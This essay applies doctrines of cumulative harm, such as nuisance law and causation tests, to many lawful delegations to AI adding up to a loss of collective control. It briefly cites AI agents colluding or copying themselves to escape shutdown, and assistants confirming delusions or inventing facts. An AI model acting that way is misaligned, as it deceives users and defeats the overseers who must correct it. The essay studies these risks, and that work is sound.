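# Legal doctrines for cumulative and aggregate harm, applied to lawful delegations to AI

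## How lawful delegations to AI can add up to a loss of collective control

Doctrines of cumulative and aggregate harm allow a court or regulator to judge many small acts by their combined effect, even though each act alone may be harmless or trivial. A familiar example is a hundred farms that each release a little waste into the same river. Versions of the idea exist in nuisance law, competition law, environmental review, the cases on the US Congress's power over commerce, financial regulation and the European Union's rules for large online platforms. Writers on artificial intelligence have described a similar possible harm. People, companies and public bodies lawfully hand decisions to AI systems one at a time, and as a combined result people may lose more control over their own institutions than anyone chose to give up.

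The systems in question are AI agents, which work through a task in a loop of planning a step, acting through software tools, observing the result and planning again. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for Australia's industry department, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) use this loop to distinguish an agent from a language model answering a single prompt. An agent's principal is the person or body whose instructions it carries out, and the provider is the company that develops the underlying model or supplies it to many principals. Delegation means giving an agent a decision or task that a person or institution used to handle.

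Much technical work on AI safety aims at intent alignment, in which an agent does what its principal intends. An intent-aligned agent told to cut a company's delivery costs does not cancel the deliveries. But intent alignment is a relation between one agent and one principal, so it does not determine how everyone else is affected when a million principals all get what they intend.

Strikes give employees leverage because their employer has nobody else to do the work. Suppose that several thousand employers each hand a little more of their office work to AI agents every year. Every agent does exactly what its principal wants, and no employer breaks a labour law or sets out to weaken the trade unions. After some years, strikes no longer stop anything, and employees have lost that leverage. This is an example of diffuse delegation, in which many people and bodies delegate separately, without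 coordinating.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the general case that humans could lose influence over society as AI replaces people in many small steps. The paper contrasts this gradual disempowerment with the more familiar scenario in which AI systems seize power abruptly, and its argument does not depend on any AI system wanting power.

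Kulveit and colleagues start from the observation that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well, but that nothing guarantees this. People keep these systems in line partly by deliberate acts such as voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. They also do it without trying, because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought. A state that lives on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to keep those citizens productive and to give them some say. Even the worst regimes in history needed people to run them, so those people kept some influence, and systems that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. Kulveit and colleagues think this unintended influence matters more than it appears to, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

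Then the dependence weakens. Competing firms have strong reasons to delegate to AI, since a company that insists on close human oversight will be slower and more expensive than a rival that does not. A provider can copy an AI agent for the price of computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers must also meet minimum wages, safety standards and social security contributions for human workers, but few equivalent requirements apply to AI labour. Expectations add to the pressure, because firms and students who believe that machines will soon do a kind of work do not invest in learning it, and the resulting shortage of skilled people makes the machines necessary.

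As the systems come to need people less, both kinds of influence shrink together. People use their wages to choose what to buy, and strikes have force because employers need labour. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. If AI replaces human labour, workers will no longer receive most of this money, and they will lose much of their influence as buyers. Where markets or governments already reward outcomes that are bad for people, capable AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.

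One part of society also cannot be relied on to correct another. Companies that profit from replacing workers with AI can spend those profits on lobbying and on influencing public opinion to obtain rules that favour further replacement. A state that draws its revenue from AI profits has less reason to resist these companies.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a harsher outcome. In relative disempowerment, people stay wealthy, perhaps through investments or state payments, but their share of economic decisions falls towards zero. Growth figures stay excellent throughout, so they don't reveal the change. In absolute disempowerment, people cannot afford land, energy or food because AI-run activity outbids them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that either loss could become permanent, that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is "not sufficient" to prevent it,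 and that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan that would.

The figures on wages and spending establish that the economy has depended on people, but not that this dependence is why institutions have treated people well. The argument depends mostly on that second claim, which the paper supports by reasoning about incentives and appealing to history. No measurement yet tests it.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online essay that its writer calls "very rough", makes the most direct objection. It goes through the paper domain by domain and argues that every convincing version of the story either needs misaligned AI or leaves power with a few people, so humanity as a whole does not lose it. If wages disappear, income goes to the human owners of capital. Aligned agents can invest for them, and governments can tax what the machines earn. With truthful AI advisers, the few people who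 head the leading states and AI companies would see their own loss of power coming and could agree to stop it. The writer guesses that all humans losing power even though alignment is solved is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

In a reply beneath the essay, a co-author of the paper wrote that much depends on what "aligned" means. If it means roughly intent alignment, where an AI system does what its developer wants and approves, and settles conflicts between those wants in a way that is not egregiously bad, then the co-author maintains that the argument holds without any misalignment. If it means that the system carries out what humanity as a whole would want on full reflection, the objection succeeds, though almost by definition. The co-author added that an institution's agents will serve the institution and not the person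 who nominally heads it. For example, the British tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, although the king has very little say in how it is raised or spent. Another commenter pointed out that kings lost their powers through rebellions and beheadings, not through a quiet slide. This weakens the example but does not affect the point about definitions.

For legal purposes, the two sides are closer than they look. The essay accepts that states may stop serving most citizens once they no longer need their labour, and disputes only whether the people at the top would lose power as well. A loss of control by most of the public is enough reason to ask whether the law can address it. The essay also advises waiting, because a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond, but how well that works depends on the legal means of response available by then.

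### What the usage data measure

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about individuals. It studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, the assistant of the AI company Anthropic, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, and the other two had also written *Gradual Disempowerment*. The study looked for "situational disempowerment", in which a person comes away with false beliefs, with value judgements that are not really their own, or having acted against their own values. Transcripts seldom show whether this happened, so the study mainly measured the potential for it. One model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work, and a larger model graded the rest from none to severe. In a check against human graders, more than 95% of the larger model's grades fell within one level of the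 human's, a fairly forgiving standard on a four-level scale.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the assistant confirms a delusion or supplies invented facts, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At an assumed hundred million conversations a day, which Sharma and colleagues consider conservative, that rate gives about 76,000 such cases daily. They expect rates to differ between providers, so this figure is best read as an indication of scale. Moderate or severe potential was far more frequent where people sought personal guidance, at roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle compared with under 1% for software development. Signs of actual harm within the conversation were rarer. In 0.048% of conversations a user seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% a user had acted on the assistant's advice or wording against their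 own values, often regretting it afterwards. Both figures are probably too low, since few people return to a chatbot to report that they were wrong to trust it.

In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received approval more often than average. If people like interactions that weaken them, at least at the time, their individual choices to delegate will not correct the trend.

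None of this shows anything about institutions, because the unit of study is one consumer in one conversation. On that approach, 76,000 such conversations are 76,000 separate possible injuries, whereas the harm described in *Gradual Disempowerment* appears only in the total. For example, a purchasing manager who fully understands her market might let an agent choose suppliers, and it might pick exactly the firms she would have picked. She would have lost nothing on the scale Sharma and colleagues use, but this is just the sort of delegation that concerns Kulveit and colleagues. Sharma and colleagues say that gradual disempowerment could occur with or without much situational disempowerment, and they leave its structural forms to future work.

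### Why obedience to law does not settle it

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues proposed a safeguard against a different danger, the agent that will commit crimes for its principal. They call an agent loyal if it consistently acts for its principal's benefit according to instructions, which is close to intent alignment. They call a loyal agent an AI henchman if it breaks the law whenever this serves the principal. A law-following AI is also loyal, but its designers build it to refuse actions that would break a defined set of laws, even when its principal orders them. O'Keefe and colleagues want legislatures to place legal duties on the agents directly. They give priority to central parts of criminal and constitutional law and to basic tort law (the law of civil wrongs), and they think the case is strongest where agents exercise government power. They do not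 insist on perfect obedience to every law, and they allow that an agent might sometimes run a legal risk. The agent would read statutes and cases in ordinary language and reason about them, including where the law is unclear, rather than follow a fixed list of prohibitions in computer code.

A law-following AI refuses only unlawful acts, and diffuse delegation doesn't involve any. When the three-thousandth employer asks its AI to take over its invoices, the request is lawful, so the AI does the work, as every other employer's AI does. A society that used only law-following AI could therefore go through the whole process that Kulveit and colleagues describe without any AI refusing a request.

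Kolt (2026) argues in *Superintelligence and Law* that advanced agents, potentially billions of them, may make rapid small decisions for individuals, companies or governments that are "individually benign but collectively destructive", and may comply with existing law as they do so. He explains that legislators and judges made that law for humans and did not have such fast and numerous actors in mind. He presents this harm as a possibility and gives no example of it having happened. He also observes that agents in different roles are likely to run on a few underlying models, so the actions of seemingly separate agents could be highly correlated. He is writing there about agents that draft and apply law, but the point applies to delegation generally. The agents of thousands of principals may behave alike even if those principals have never communicated.

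Risk frameworks for multiple agents do not necessarily cover this cumulative loss of control. Reid and colleagues confine their analysis to failures that arise when two or more agents interact, such as collusion, or agents that copy themselves and escape shutdown. They warn that human agency and democratic accountability could in time be undermined, but by interaction again, in the form of communication between agents that people cannot understand. Their analysis therefore does not cover a thousand public bodies that each run one well-behaved agent, if those agents never contact each other, however large their combined effect on society.

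Kolt tempers his own worry by pointing out that law has had to deal for centuries with systemic harm from corporations and governments, whose capabilities exceed those of any person. Judges have had to work out what care to expect of a reasonable corporation and whether a government can have a guilty mind. He calls the record "mixed" and notes that corporations, once the law recognised them, became able to shape it to their own ends.

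The comparison with corporations is a fair answer on power and scale, but it is weaker on the number of actors involved. A corporation has a name, an address and directors whom a court can summon, while several thousand employers who never consulted one another share none of these. Closer precedents come from situations in which many parties contributed to the damage and a court or legislature had to decide whether any one of them had done wrong.

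## What a rule must say before one act can count as part of an aggregate

*Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan 2011) describes a village that lives on the fish in a small lake. The stock renews itself as long as everyone keeps to a fixed catch. One extra fish seems to make no difference, but if several dozen people each take one, the stock collapses and the whole village suffers. If the village wanted a law to prevent this, a ban on ruining the lake would be useless, because no single fisher ruins it. A workable law has to settle five questions.

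1. Whom does the rule bind? It might bind the fishers, the boatyard that supplies them, or only a council with power to close the lake.
2. What does it add up? The total could consist of fish, boats or days on the water, and it could cover one season or many.
3. At what level does the total become unlawful? Without a level, nobody can distinguish the first extra fish, which is harmless, from the one that goes too far.
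4. What makes one act count? The law might count every fish, only those above a personal allowance, or only those that people land after the lake has reached its limit.
5. What must the contributor then do? A fisher might have to stop, buy a permit, pay towards restocking or simply report the catch.

If any answer is missing, a fisher cannot use the law to decide whether to keep the fish in her net. A law-following AI has the same difficulty, because it must judge one request at a time and refuses only unlawful ones.

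Whom the rule binds can settle a case before the other questions arise. A law that forbids each fisher to land more than ten fish binds the contributors, the people whose acts make up the total. A law that lets the council close the lake when stocks run low only empowers an authority, and until the council uses that power, everyone may lawfully keep fishing, however harmful the total catch has become. A constitution can likewise empower a legislature to regulate small acts because of their combined effect, but nobody has a new duty until the legislature passes a statute. An AI that refused a request because some authority could have prohibited it would be making a decision that belongs to that authority.

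Legislatures and courts made most of the doctrines on aggregate harm before AI agents existed, so it is fair to ask both whether each doctrine already applies to a particular delegation and whether a legislature could enact a similar rule for delegation to AI. A fishing law does not apply to delegation, but it is quite a good model for a new rule, because a legislature could cap the number of bodies that delegate to AI, much as it caps a catch.

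### The planning case

In an invented case, a state has 1,000 local authorities, and each receives 2,000 planning applications (requests for permission to build) a year. State law lets every authority hand the first decision on each application to an AI agent, and 750 have done so. Three providers supply 50, 30 and 20 per cent of those authorities. Authorities that delegate no longer need to employ and train planners, and once more than 700 have delegated, too few trained planners remain in the state to run the system without AI. The 751st authority now asks a law-following AI to take over its first decisions.

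All 750 delegations were lawful, and the new one would be too. The legislature allowed each authority to delegate, but it never decided that the state should become unable to manage without AI. That inability is the aggregate harm, and it began when the 701st authority delegated.

A legislature could sensibly count these delegations by authority, by decision or by provider. Three quarters of the authorities have delegated to AI agents. Agents also handle three quarters of the decisions, or 1.5 million of the state's 2 million applications, but the proportions match only because the authorities are all the same size. The largest provider supplies 375 authorities, so its agents make 750,000 first decisions a year. A rule meant to preserve human skills would sensibly count authorities, since they employ the planners. A legislature more worried about Kolt's point that agents built on the same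 model may all behave alike would do better to count decisions per provider.

### The but-for test and its repairs

Courts usually decide whether an act caused a harm by asking whether the harm would have happened without it (the but-for test). According to CALI's *Negligence*, a chapter in an American casebook, a careless act typically fails this test if the injuries would have been the same without it, though cases with several causes may need a different test.

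Removing any one of the 750 authorities leaves 749, still more than 700. The state would still have too few planners, so the test does not count that authority as a cause. The same is true of every other authority, so none of them counts as a cause of the shortage they plainly produced together.

The test gives a different answer when applied to groups. Without any 50 of the authorities, the total would fall to 700 and the state could manage. Even the smallest provider supplies 150, so without its customers the total would be 600. Each of the three providers is therefore a but-for cause of the shortage, assuming its customers would otherwise have kept their planners instead of buying from a competitor. A provider would certainly dispute that assumption, and it would be hard to prove. Still, causation would be much easier to establish under a rule that bound providers than under one that bound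 local authorities.

Lawyers have long known that the but-for test can clear everyone of liability. In the standard example, two people carelessly light separate fires, which merge and burn down a house that either fire would have destroyed alone. Each person can truthfully say that the house would have burned anyway. Section 27 of the American Law Institute's third *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of the common law, deals with such multiple sufficient causes. Sebok (2024) explains that under this section a tort is complete when two wrongful acts, each sufficient for the injury, cause it simultaneously. Sebok's *Damages* calls this the "Anderson Rule", under which a second sufficient cause does not stop a tortious actor from being a cause in fact.

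In the planning case, unlike in the two-fires case, no single delegation would be enough to cause the shortage, and no one commits a tort. The Anderson rule stops a careless person from escaping liability by pointing to another cause, but it doesn't make a lawful act wrongful.

Another repair, the NESS test, works better for causes that are too weak to do the damage alone. It treats an act as a cause if the act is a necessary element of a set of conditions that is sufficient for the harm. Any 701 of the 750 authorities are enough to produce the shortage, but 700 are not, so each authority in a set of 701 is necessary to that set. Each of the 750 belongs to many such sets, so each is a cause of the shortage as it exists today.

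Much then depends on how a rule describes the harm. If the harm is the original loss of capacity, the last 49 delegations came too late to cause it, and the 751st would too. If the harm is the continuing shortage, the 751st authority would help sustain it. It would also make recovery slightly harder, since 51 authorities would have to rebuild their planning departments instead of 50.

The UK Supreme Court's *The Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and others* (2021) decided whether insurance policies covered business losses from COVID-19 and the public health measures against it. No single infection had made the government act, but the judges accepted that each case of illness that had occurred by the date of a measure was an equally effective cause of that measure. They compared this to twenty people pushing a bus over a cliff when thirteen or fourteen would have been enough.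 This reasoning is close to what the planning case requires, but the judges were interpreting insurance contracts, and nobody had accused the people who fell ill of wrongdoing.

American courts seem reluctant to go far in this direction. A commentary from Harvard Law School's Petrie-Flom Center (2022) described the multiple-sufficient-causes approach as seldom used and reported that the American Law Institute faced calls to abandon it. Garmisa (2021) reported that Massachusetts's highest court kept the but-for test for most cases, including those with several alleged causes. An authority that counted as a cause could still invoke tort law's separate exclusion for trivial contributions.

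### Expected contribution

Kagan considers what a person should expect from an act before doing it, rather than who turned out to cause the harm. His main example is a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens after every 25 sales, so most purchases change nothing. A buyer has a 1 in 25 chance of affecting 25 chickens, which is one chicken on average. The expected harm is the same as if the butcher ordered a replacement for every bird sold.

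He then points out that a buyer makes a difference only if the day's total is an exact multiple of 25, whatever her place in the queue. If 67 people buy chickens, the butcher orders two crates, as he would for 66. Even the fiftieth buyer makes no difference, because without her the next customer would bring the total to 50. But if exactly 50 people buy, any one of them could have prevented the second order by staying away.

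The same method works for delegation. Suppose that an authority knows only that the final number of other delegating authorities is equally likely to be any whole number from 651 to 750. Its own delegation is decisive only if exactly 700 others delegate, because it then brings the total to 701. There are 100 possible numbers and only one of them is 700, so the chance of being decisive is 1 in 100. If H is the size of the harm, then

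expected contribution = (1/100 × H) + (99/100 × 0) = H/100.

If the state valued the loss of its planning capacity at 500 million dollars, the expected contribution would be 5 million dollars. On Kagan's approach, the authority should not delegate if the benefit is smaller than that.

If 701 authorities divided the harm equally, each one's share would be H/701, about a seventh of the expected contribution. Kagan rejects equal shares because membership of a harmful group does not show what one's own act changes. He uses an example from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in which five people save 25 lives although four would have been enough. If each rescuer gets credit for five lives, the fifth could justify joining in even when someone else, whom only he could have saved, dies as a result.

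An act's expected contribution can fall to zero when the actor knows how others will act. Kagan imagines a shopper who learns from reliable informants that exactly 66 other people will buy chickens today. Her purchase then cannot affect the order, and he accepts that his argument no longer shows it to be wrong. The 751st authority may be in her position. If it knows that 750 others have delegated and that none will go back, its chance of being decisive is zero, not 1 in 100. A public register of delegations could therefore make latecomers feel free to add to the total, unless the law attached some duty to the total itself.

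Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences*, opposes this whole approach to the problem. Nefsky, in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, reports Budolfson's argument that even if one car trip pushes emissions over a dangerous threshold, other drivers would have crossed it an imperceptible moment later. She replies that a tiny chance of making a difference remains, because emissions might peak exactly at a threshold. For the same reason, the figure of 1 in 100 holds only if delegation might stop at 701. If all 1,000 authorities are certain to delegate eventually, one refusal only delays the shortage.

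Nefsky's further objection would apply even if the calculation worked. She imagines Ms Lavish, who drives her SUV for fun most Sundays and often flies away for weekends, and Ms Green, who barely uses her old car except for an occasional trip to hike in the woods. If one trip by each produces the same emissions and the same benefit, both trips have the same expected value. The method therefore implies that both trips are wrong or neither is, although Ms Green's seems perfectly acceptable. Similarly, an authority that had kept people in charge of everything except planning would get the same answer as one that had delegated all its services. A legislature could avoid this by giving each authority an overall allowance, so that the rule took account of more than the latest request.

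### Why an act belongs to the group

Expected contribution requires some point at which one more act matters. Parfit's case of the harmless torturers appears to have no such point. Nefsky's *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm* describes a victim wired to a machine with a thousand settings. Each of a thousand torturers turns the dial up by one. No single turn makes a difference the victim can feel, but the final setting is excruciating. Each torturer can say that the pain would have been just as bad without him.

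Kagan denies that such a case is possible. He imagines asking the victim at each setting of the dial whether he is in pain. If neighbouring settings always felt the same, the victim would give the same answer at every setting. But he answers no at the first and yes at the last, so his answer must change somewhere, and there one turn of the dial made a difference. Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, judges that Nefsky exposed serious shortcomings in Kagan's argument but did not show that its conclusion was false.

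This proof concerns what a person feels, so it doesn't establish that a planning system has an exact breaking point. *Difference‐Making Under Metaphysical Indeterminacy* (*Philosophy & Public Affairs*) goes further and argues that sometimes there may be no fact about whether a given total is harmful. A real state would probably lose its capacity gradually, and the exact threshold of 700 is part of the invented example. Yet legislatures often set exact limits where the harm has no exact threshold, as they do with speed limits. One act can then definitely take a total over the limit, even if the damage has no clear beginning.

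Parfit proposed that an act which harms nobody may still be wrong because it is "one of a set of acts that together harm other ...". A law on aggregate harm needs a very similar principle. Nefsky objects that a torturer whose act makes no difference can deny that his act belongs to the set. She argues that listing the acts in the set would not answer him, because the principle must also explain what makes an act part of the set and why being part of it makes the act wrong.

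She considers the philosopher Christopher Kutz's proposal that people act together when each intends to do a part in a shared project. Someone who fills a bucket to wet the sand for a sandcastle is helping to build it, but someone who fills one to pour over a friend's head is not. This would cover a group of authorities that planned together to abolish human planning, but not diffuse delegation, just as it does not cover ordinary drivers, who pollute without any common aim. Katz, writing about consumers, also finds it hard to see a purchase as joining a group action, but he argues that it can still contribute causally to a harm that would have occurred anyway.

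In *Featured Philosop-her*, a blog post about her own work, Nefsky (2016) suggests that an act can help to bring about an outcome without making a difference to it. She limits this to acts that make progress towards the outcome and excludes superfluous ones. The 751st delegation looks superfluous to the original loss of planners, but arguably it is not superfluous to the continuing shortage, because it makes the shortage harder to reverse.

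A legislature could define which acts count as part of the aggregate. Its statute might apply to local authorities, set a limit of 700 that have delegated first decisions, and count as part of the aggregate every new delegation that would take or keep the total above that limit. It could then require each authority making such a delegation to keep enough trained planners to decide its own applications. An AI agent could apply that statute to the 751st request by checking a register, even if nobody could prove that the authority making the request had caused the shortage.

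## Nuisance law and the many small contributors

Judges have sometimes decided which acts belong to an aggregate without a statute to guide them, and many of the clearest examples come from nuisance law. A private nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with someone's use or enjoyment of land, such as factory smoke that drifts into a neighbour's house. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the general public. The traditional example is obstructing a highway.

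Public nuisance began as a crime. In *Smith v Fonterra*, the Supreme Court of New Zealand (2024) traces private claims back to 1535, when a blocked highway kept a man from reaching his land. One judge thought he could sue because the obstruction had hurt him more than it hurt the general public. Later courts followed that opinion, though who may sue remains a difficult question. The defendant need not have been careless, but the kind of harm must have been foreseeable, and the interference must be substantial and unreasonable.

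Section 821B of the American Law Institute's second *Restatement of Torts* lists three circumstances, any of which can make an interference with a public right unreasonable. The conduct may significantly affect public health, safety, peace, comfort or convenience. A statute or regulation may forbid it. Or it may be continuous or have lasting effects, and the person responsible knows, or has reason to know, that it significantly affects the public right. Conduct that breaks no other law may therefore still be a public nuisance, which makes the doctrine promising for harm that arises from many people's lawful delegations to AI.

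### A hundred wheelbarrows and fifteen buckets of blood

In *Thorpe v Brumfitt* (1873), the tenant of an English inn sued several people who left carts and wagons standing in the passage to his yard while they loaded and unloaded. Bartlett (1906) recounts the case in *Warren v. Parkhurst*, a judgment of New York's highest court. The defendants objected that they had acted independently and that the tenant had not shown how much of the obstruction each had caused. Lord Justice James replied that the tenant probably could not show this and did not need to. He reasoned that one wheelbarrow left on a path may inconvenience nobody, but a hundred may cause serious inconvenience, and it is no defense for any one of the owners that his own wheelbarrow does no damage. The court upheld an injunction forbidding the defendants to leave anything standing in the passage when others needed it.

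In *Woodyear v. Schaefer* (1881), the Supreme Court of Maryland applied the same rule to a defendant who contributed a very small share of the harm. A Baltimore miller depended on a stream so foul that in hot weather the stench made most of his workers sick, and he sometimes had to stop the mill. He sued one butcher, whose slaughterhouse stood about a mile upstream. The butcher admitted releasing an average of up to fifteen buckets of blood a week, but said nobody could detect it more than a hundred yards below his premises. Many other slaughterhouses, along with breweries and soap factories, polluted the same stream.

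The judges granted an injunction even though they accepted that the butcher's share was slight and that stopping him would leave the miller almost as badly off as before. They reasoned that one drop of poison in a cup may be harmless, but if fifty people each add a drop, the drinker may die, and it would be wrong to hold none of them responsible. The butcher warned that such orders would ruin his trade. The judges doubted this because butchers elsewhere had found ways to sell the waste.

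The but-for test would have cleared the butcher, because his absence would have changed so little. *Crossley v Lightowler* (1867), an English case about a dye works, provides a good reason for a court to stop such a polluter anyway. The dye works' owners argued that other manufacturers had already fouled the river. According to the Supreme Court of New Zealand, the Lord Chancellor replied that this defence would in effect make the dye works' pollution lawful, so it could continue even if the claimant got all the other polluters to stop. If every polluter could use this defence, nobody could win the first lawsuit, and the river would stay dirty. The Maryland judges likewise expected that the miller might have to sue the other polluters afterwards.

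Bartlett quotes a federal judge in California who dealt with several hydraulic mines whose debris mixed in a river before it reached the land below. The mines' operators had not agreed on anything, but the judge found "co-operation in fact, if not in intent", which was enough for an injunction. Courts in nuisance cases therefore do not need the shared purpose that Kutz's account of group action requires.

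Bartlett also discusses *Hillman v. Newington* (1880), a California case in which the claimant was entitled to a fixed amount of water from a creek. Several people diverted water and together left him short, though perhaps none of them took enough to do so alone. The judges treated the wrong as joint because no one acting alone would have committed any wrong. The planning case has a similar structure. The state can manage without AI only if at least 300 of the 1,000 authorities keep their planners, and each delegation reduces the number that do by one. But unlike the claimant in *Hillman*, who had a right to his water, no one has a legal right to 300 working planning departments.

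### What each contributor knew

In *Lambton v Mellish* (1894), two merry-go-round operators each played an organ, and the combined music was a nuisance. Mr Justice Chitty held that when the acts of two people together amount to a wrong, each is liable, "each being aware of what the other is doing". Lord Justice James had not mentioned awareness in his wheelbarrow example, and the Maryland judges did not ask what the butcher knew about the breweries. Two organists within earshot know about each other, but with dozens of contributors a court may have to infer that each knew what the others were doing.

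Kellogg (1904), in *Warren v. Parkhurst*, made that inference at an earlier stage of the New York case. The claimant had sued the owners of mills and tanneries along Cayadutta Creek (26 by Kellogg's count, 40 by Bartlett's on appeal). The claimant stated that the pollution from any one of them would have done him only nominal damage. Because their drains were permanent and lay within a few miles of each other, Kellogg thought it fair to assume that every owner knew about the other drains and the smell they produced together.

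Kellogg did not treat the owners as deliberate wrongdoers. Anyone with land along a stream may make reasonable use of it, which can include letting some waste into the water. One mill's discharge might therefore be lawful if no other mill drained into the creek, but become unlawful because of what the others added. Kellogg allowed the claim to go ahead, and Bartlett's court upheld his ruling, but neither judge decided whether the mills had to stop.

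Under section 840E of the second *Restatement*, other people's contributions generally do not excuse a defendant's own. If a contribution would be reasonable by itself, the commentary says that liability depends on whether the contributor knows what the others are doing, because this knowledge can make it unreasonable to add more. For example, releasing a little waste into a stream can be unreasonable if the person knows that other people's pollution has already brought the stream close to serious harm.

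In the planning case, if the 751st authority learned of the earlier delegations from a public register, its own delegation could therefore become unreasonable. On Kagan's approach, the same information left it free to delegate. Knowledge would be even easier to prove against a provider, since it has a list of its own customers.

### Orders to stop and orders to pay

Judges have been more willing to grant injunctions against small contributors than to award damages for past losses. In *Woodyear*, the difficulty of dividing the damage among so many polluters was a reason to grant an injunction, because the miller would otherwise have won trivial sums in one lawsuit after another. The Supreme Court of New Zealand likewise suggests that a claim for compensation may require a closer examination of causation. An injunction governs future conduct, so the judge decides whether the activity may continue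 and has considerable freedom in setting the terms.

Under the traditional rule, a contributor that is held liable pays only for its own part of the harm. Bartlett cites a Minnesota decision that allowed a claimant to recover from each defendant in proportion to its contribution to the nuisance, and Kellogg suggested a separate inquiry into the damage each mill had done. The claimant in *Warren* asked for $1,000. If that was his whole loss and one tannery had supplied 3 per cent of the pollution, the tannery would owe him $30.

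Proving each defendant's percentage of the harm is hard, so section 433B of the second *Restatement* places the burden of proof on a defendant who wants to limit its liability to its own share. The commentary concedes that this could be unfair if a hundred factories each added a little pollution and each had to pay for all the harm because it could not prove how much it had caused.

Under section 36 of the third *Restatement*, a person whose negligent conduct was only a trivial part of a set of causes that together produced a harm is not liable for that harm. This exclusion applies only if the harm would have happened without that person's conduct. The section sets no percentage for what counts as trivial. One authority among 751 would have made about 0.13 per cent of the delegations and, if sued for damages, would surely call that trivial. But section 36 covers negligence that causes physical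 or emotional harm, so it would not clearly have protected the Maryland butcher from an injunction.

Nuisance law has its own lower limit. In *Smith v Fonterra*, the judges said that people who travel, heat their homes and cook do not interfere with public rights substantially enough to be liable, although these activities collectively contribute to climate change. They suggested that such acts may be something people must accept as part of living in society. Nuisance law would therefore probably not cover a harm that came entirely from households, however large it became. Delegation to AI by millions of consumers would raise the same problem, but delegation by a thousand public authorities might not.

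### Claims over world emissions

Saúl Luciano Lliuya owns a house below a glacial lake in Huaraz, Peru. EAPIL's *The Regional Court of Hamm Rules on Saul Luciano Lliuya v. RWE* (2025) describes his claim that carbon dioxide from the power plants of RWE, a German energy company, had helped melt the glacier and increased the risk of a flood. According to Noerr's *Lliuya v RWE* (2025), he wanted a German court to declare that RWE must pay part of the cost of protecting his house, in proportion to its share of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. CMS's *Hamm Higher Regional Court dismisses Lliuya v RWE climate action* gives that share as 0.47 per cent at first and 0.38 per cent by the end. If the protection cost a million euros, RWE would owe €3,800 at the lower figure.

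The Regional Court in Essen dismissed the claim in 2016, partly on a version of the but-for test. According to the law firm Ashurst, the court reasoned that the flood risk would have remained without RWE's emissions, that nobody could separate the company's gases from everyone else's, and that one emitter's contribution was too small to increase the danger significantly.

On 28 May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm also ruled against Lliuya, but on much narrower grounds. According to Columbia Law School's *What Lliuya v. RWE Means for Climate Change Loss and Damage Claims*, the judges accepted that companies with very large emissions can in principle be liable under German civil law for climate harm to which they contribute. Linklaters' *Peruvian farmer's defeat against RWE* explains that the lawfulness of RWE's conduct did not decide liability, which depended on the emissions' effect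 on the property. The court therefore rejected defences based on environmental permits, emissions trading and RWE's claimed statutory mandate to provide a public service. Linklaters objects that this approach ignores the legislature's decisions and disturbs legal certainty and the separation of powers.

Lliuya lost because the section of the German Civil Code he relied on requires imminent danger (Verfassungsblog, 2025), and the danger to his house was not imminent. The Wuppertal Institute's *A Historic Verdict for Global Climate Justice* reports that the court's experts put the chance of a flood wave reaching the house at 1 per cent over 30 years, with water no more than 20 centimetres deep. Lliuya's experts thought these estimates gave too little weight to future warming and rockfalls. The judges took no evidence on how much RWE had contributed to the risk, so they never had to apply their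 principle to an actual share.

In *Smith v Fonterra*, the climate advocate Mike Smith, who claims legal and customary Māori interests in coastal land, sued large emitters and fuel suppliers. He argued that they accounted for about a third of New Zealand's reported emissions. They replied that they had no connection to at least 99.8 per cent of the world's emissions. The Court of Appeal dismissed the claim before trial, reasoning that earlier nuisance cases involved a limited number of known polluters who were all before the court. The Supreme Court disagreed, citing *Woodyear* and other river cases in which many of the polluters were absent. It allowed the claim to go to trial, including against the fuel suppliers, without deciding whether anyone was liable. Whether a supplier can be held liable for its customers' combined acts also matters for AI providers and is central to the American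 opioid suits.

The New Zealand claim can no longer succeed unless the law changes again. Columbia Law School's *New Zealand Legislates Away Climate Tort, Part I* reports that Parliament voted 67 to 53 on 18 August 2026 to bar tort liability for climate change caused by greenhouse gases, including in pending cases. The Act received assent on 23 August, according to the New Zealand Parliament's *Climate Change Response (Tort Liability) Amendment Bill* (2026). Smith has challenged the government's decision to introduce the legislation. Linklaters' *New Zealand introduces statutory bar on climate change related tort* mentions proposals for similar bars in Germany and the United States. The Act covers only climate change, so the Supreme Court's general account of public nuisance still stands.

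In *Suncor v. Boulder County*, the county and city of Boulder, Colorado, sued the oil companies Suncor and Exxon Mobil in 2018 for damages but did not seek an injunction (Spencer Fane, *Climate Change on Trial*). The claims include both public and private nuisance (Transnational Litigation Blog, *Cert Grant in Climate Case*, 2026). Colorado's highest court let the case proceed, distinguishing compensation for wrongful conduct from an attempt to regulate emissions (Center for Climate Integrity, a campaign group, *Boulder and Exxon's Coming Supreme Court Clash, Explained*).

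In February 2026 the US Supreme Court agreed to hear the companies' appeal. *Climate change lawsuit to kick off Supreme Court's next term* (Bomboy, 2026) reports that the justices scheduled it as the first case of the term beginning in October. Ballotpedia's *Suncor Energy Inc. v. County Commissioners of Boulder County* lists two questions: whether federal law rules out such claims under state law, and whether the Court has jurisdiction. The justices can answer both without deciding how small a contribution can be and still count.

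### Control over public decisions as a public right

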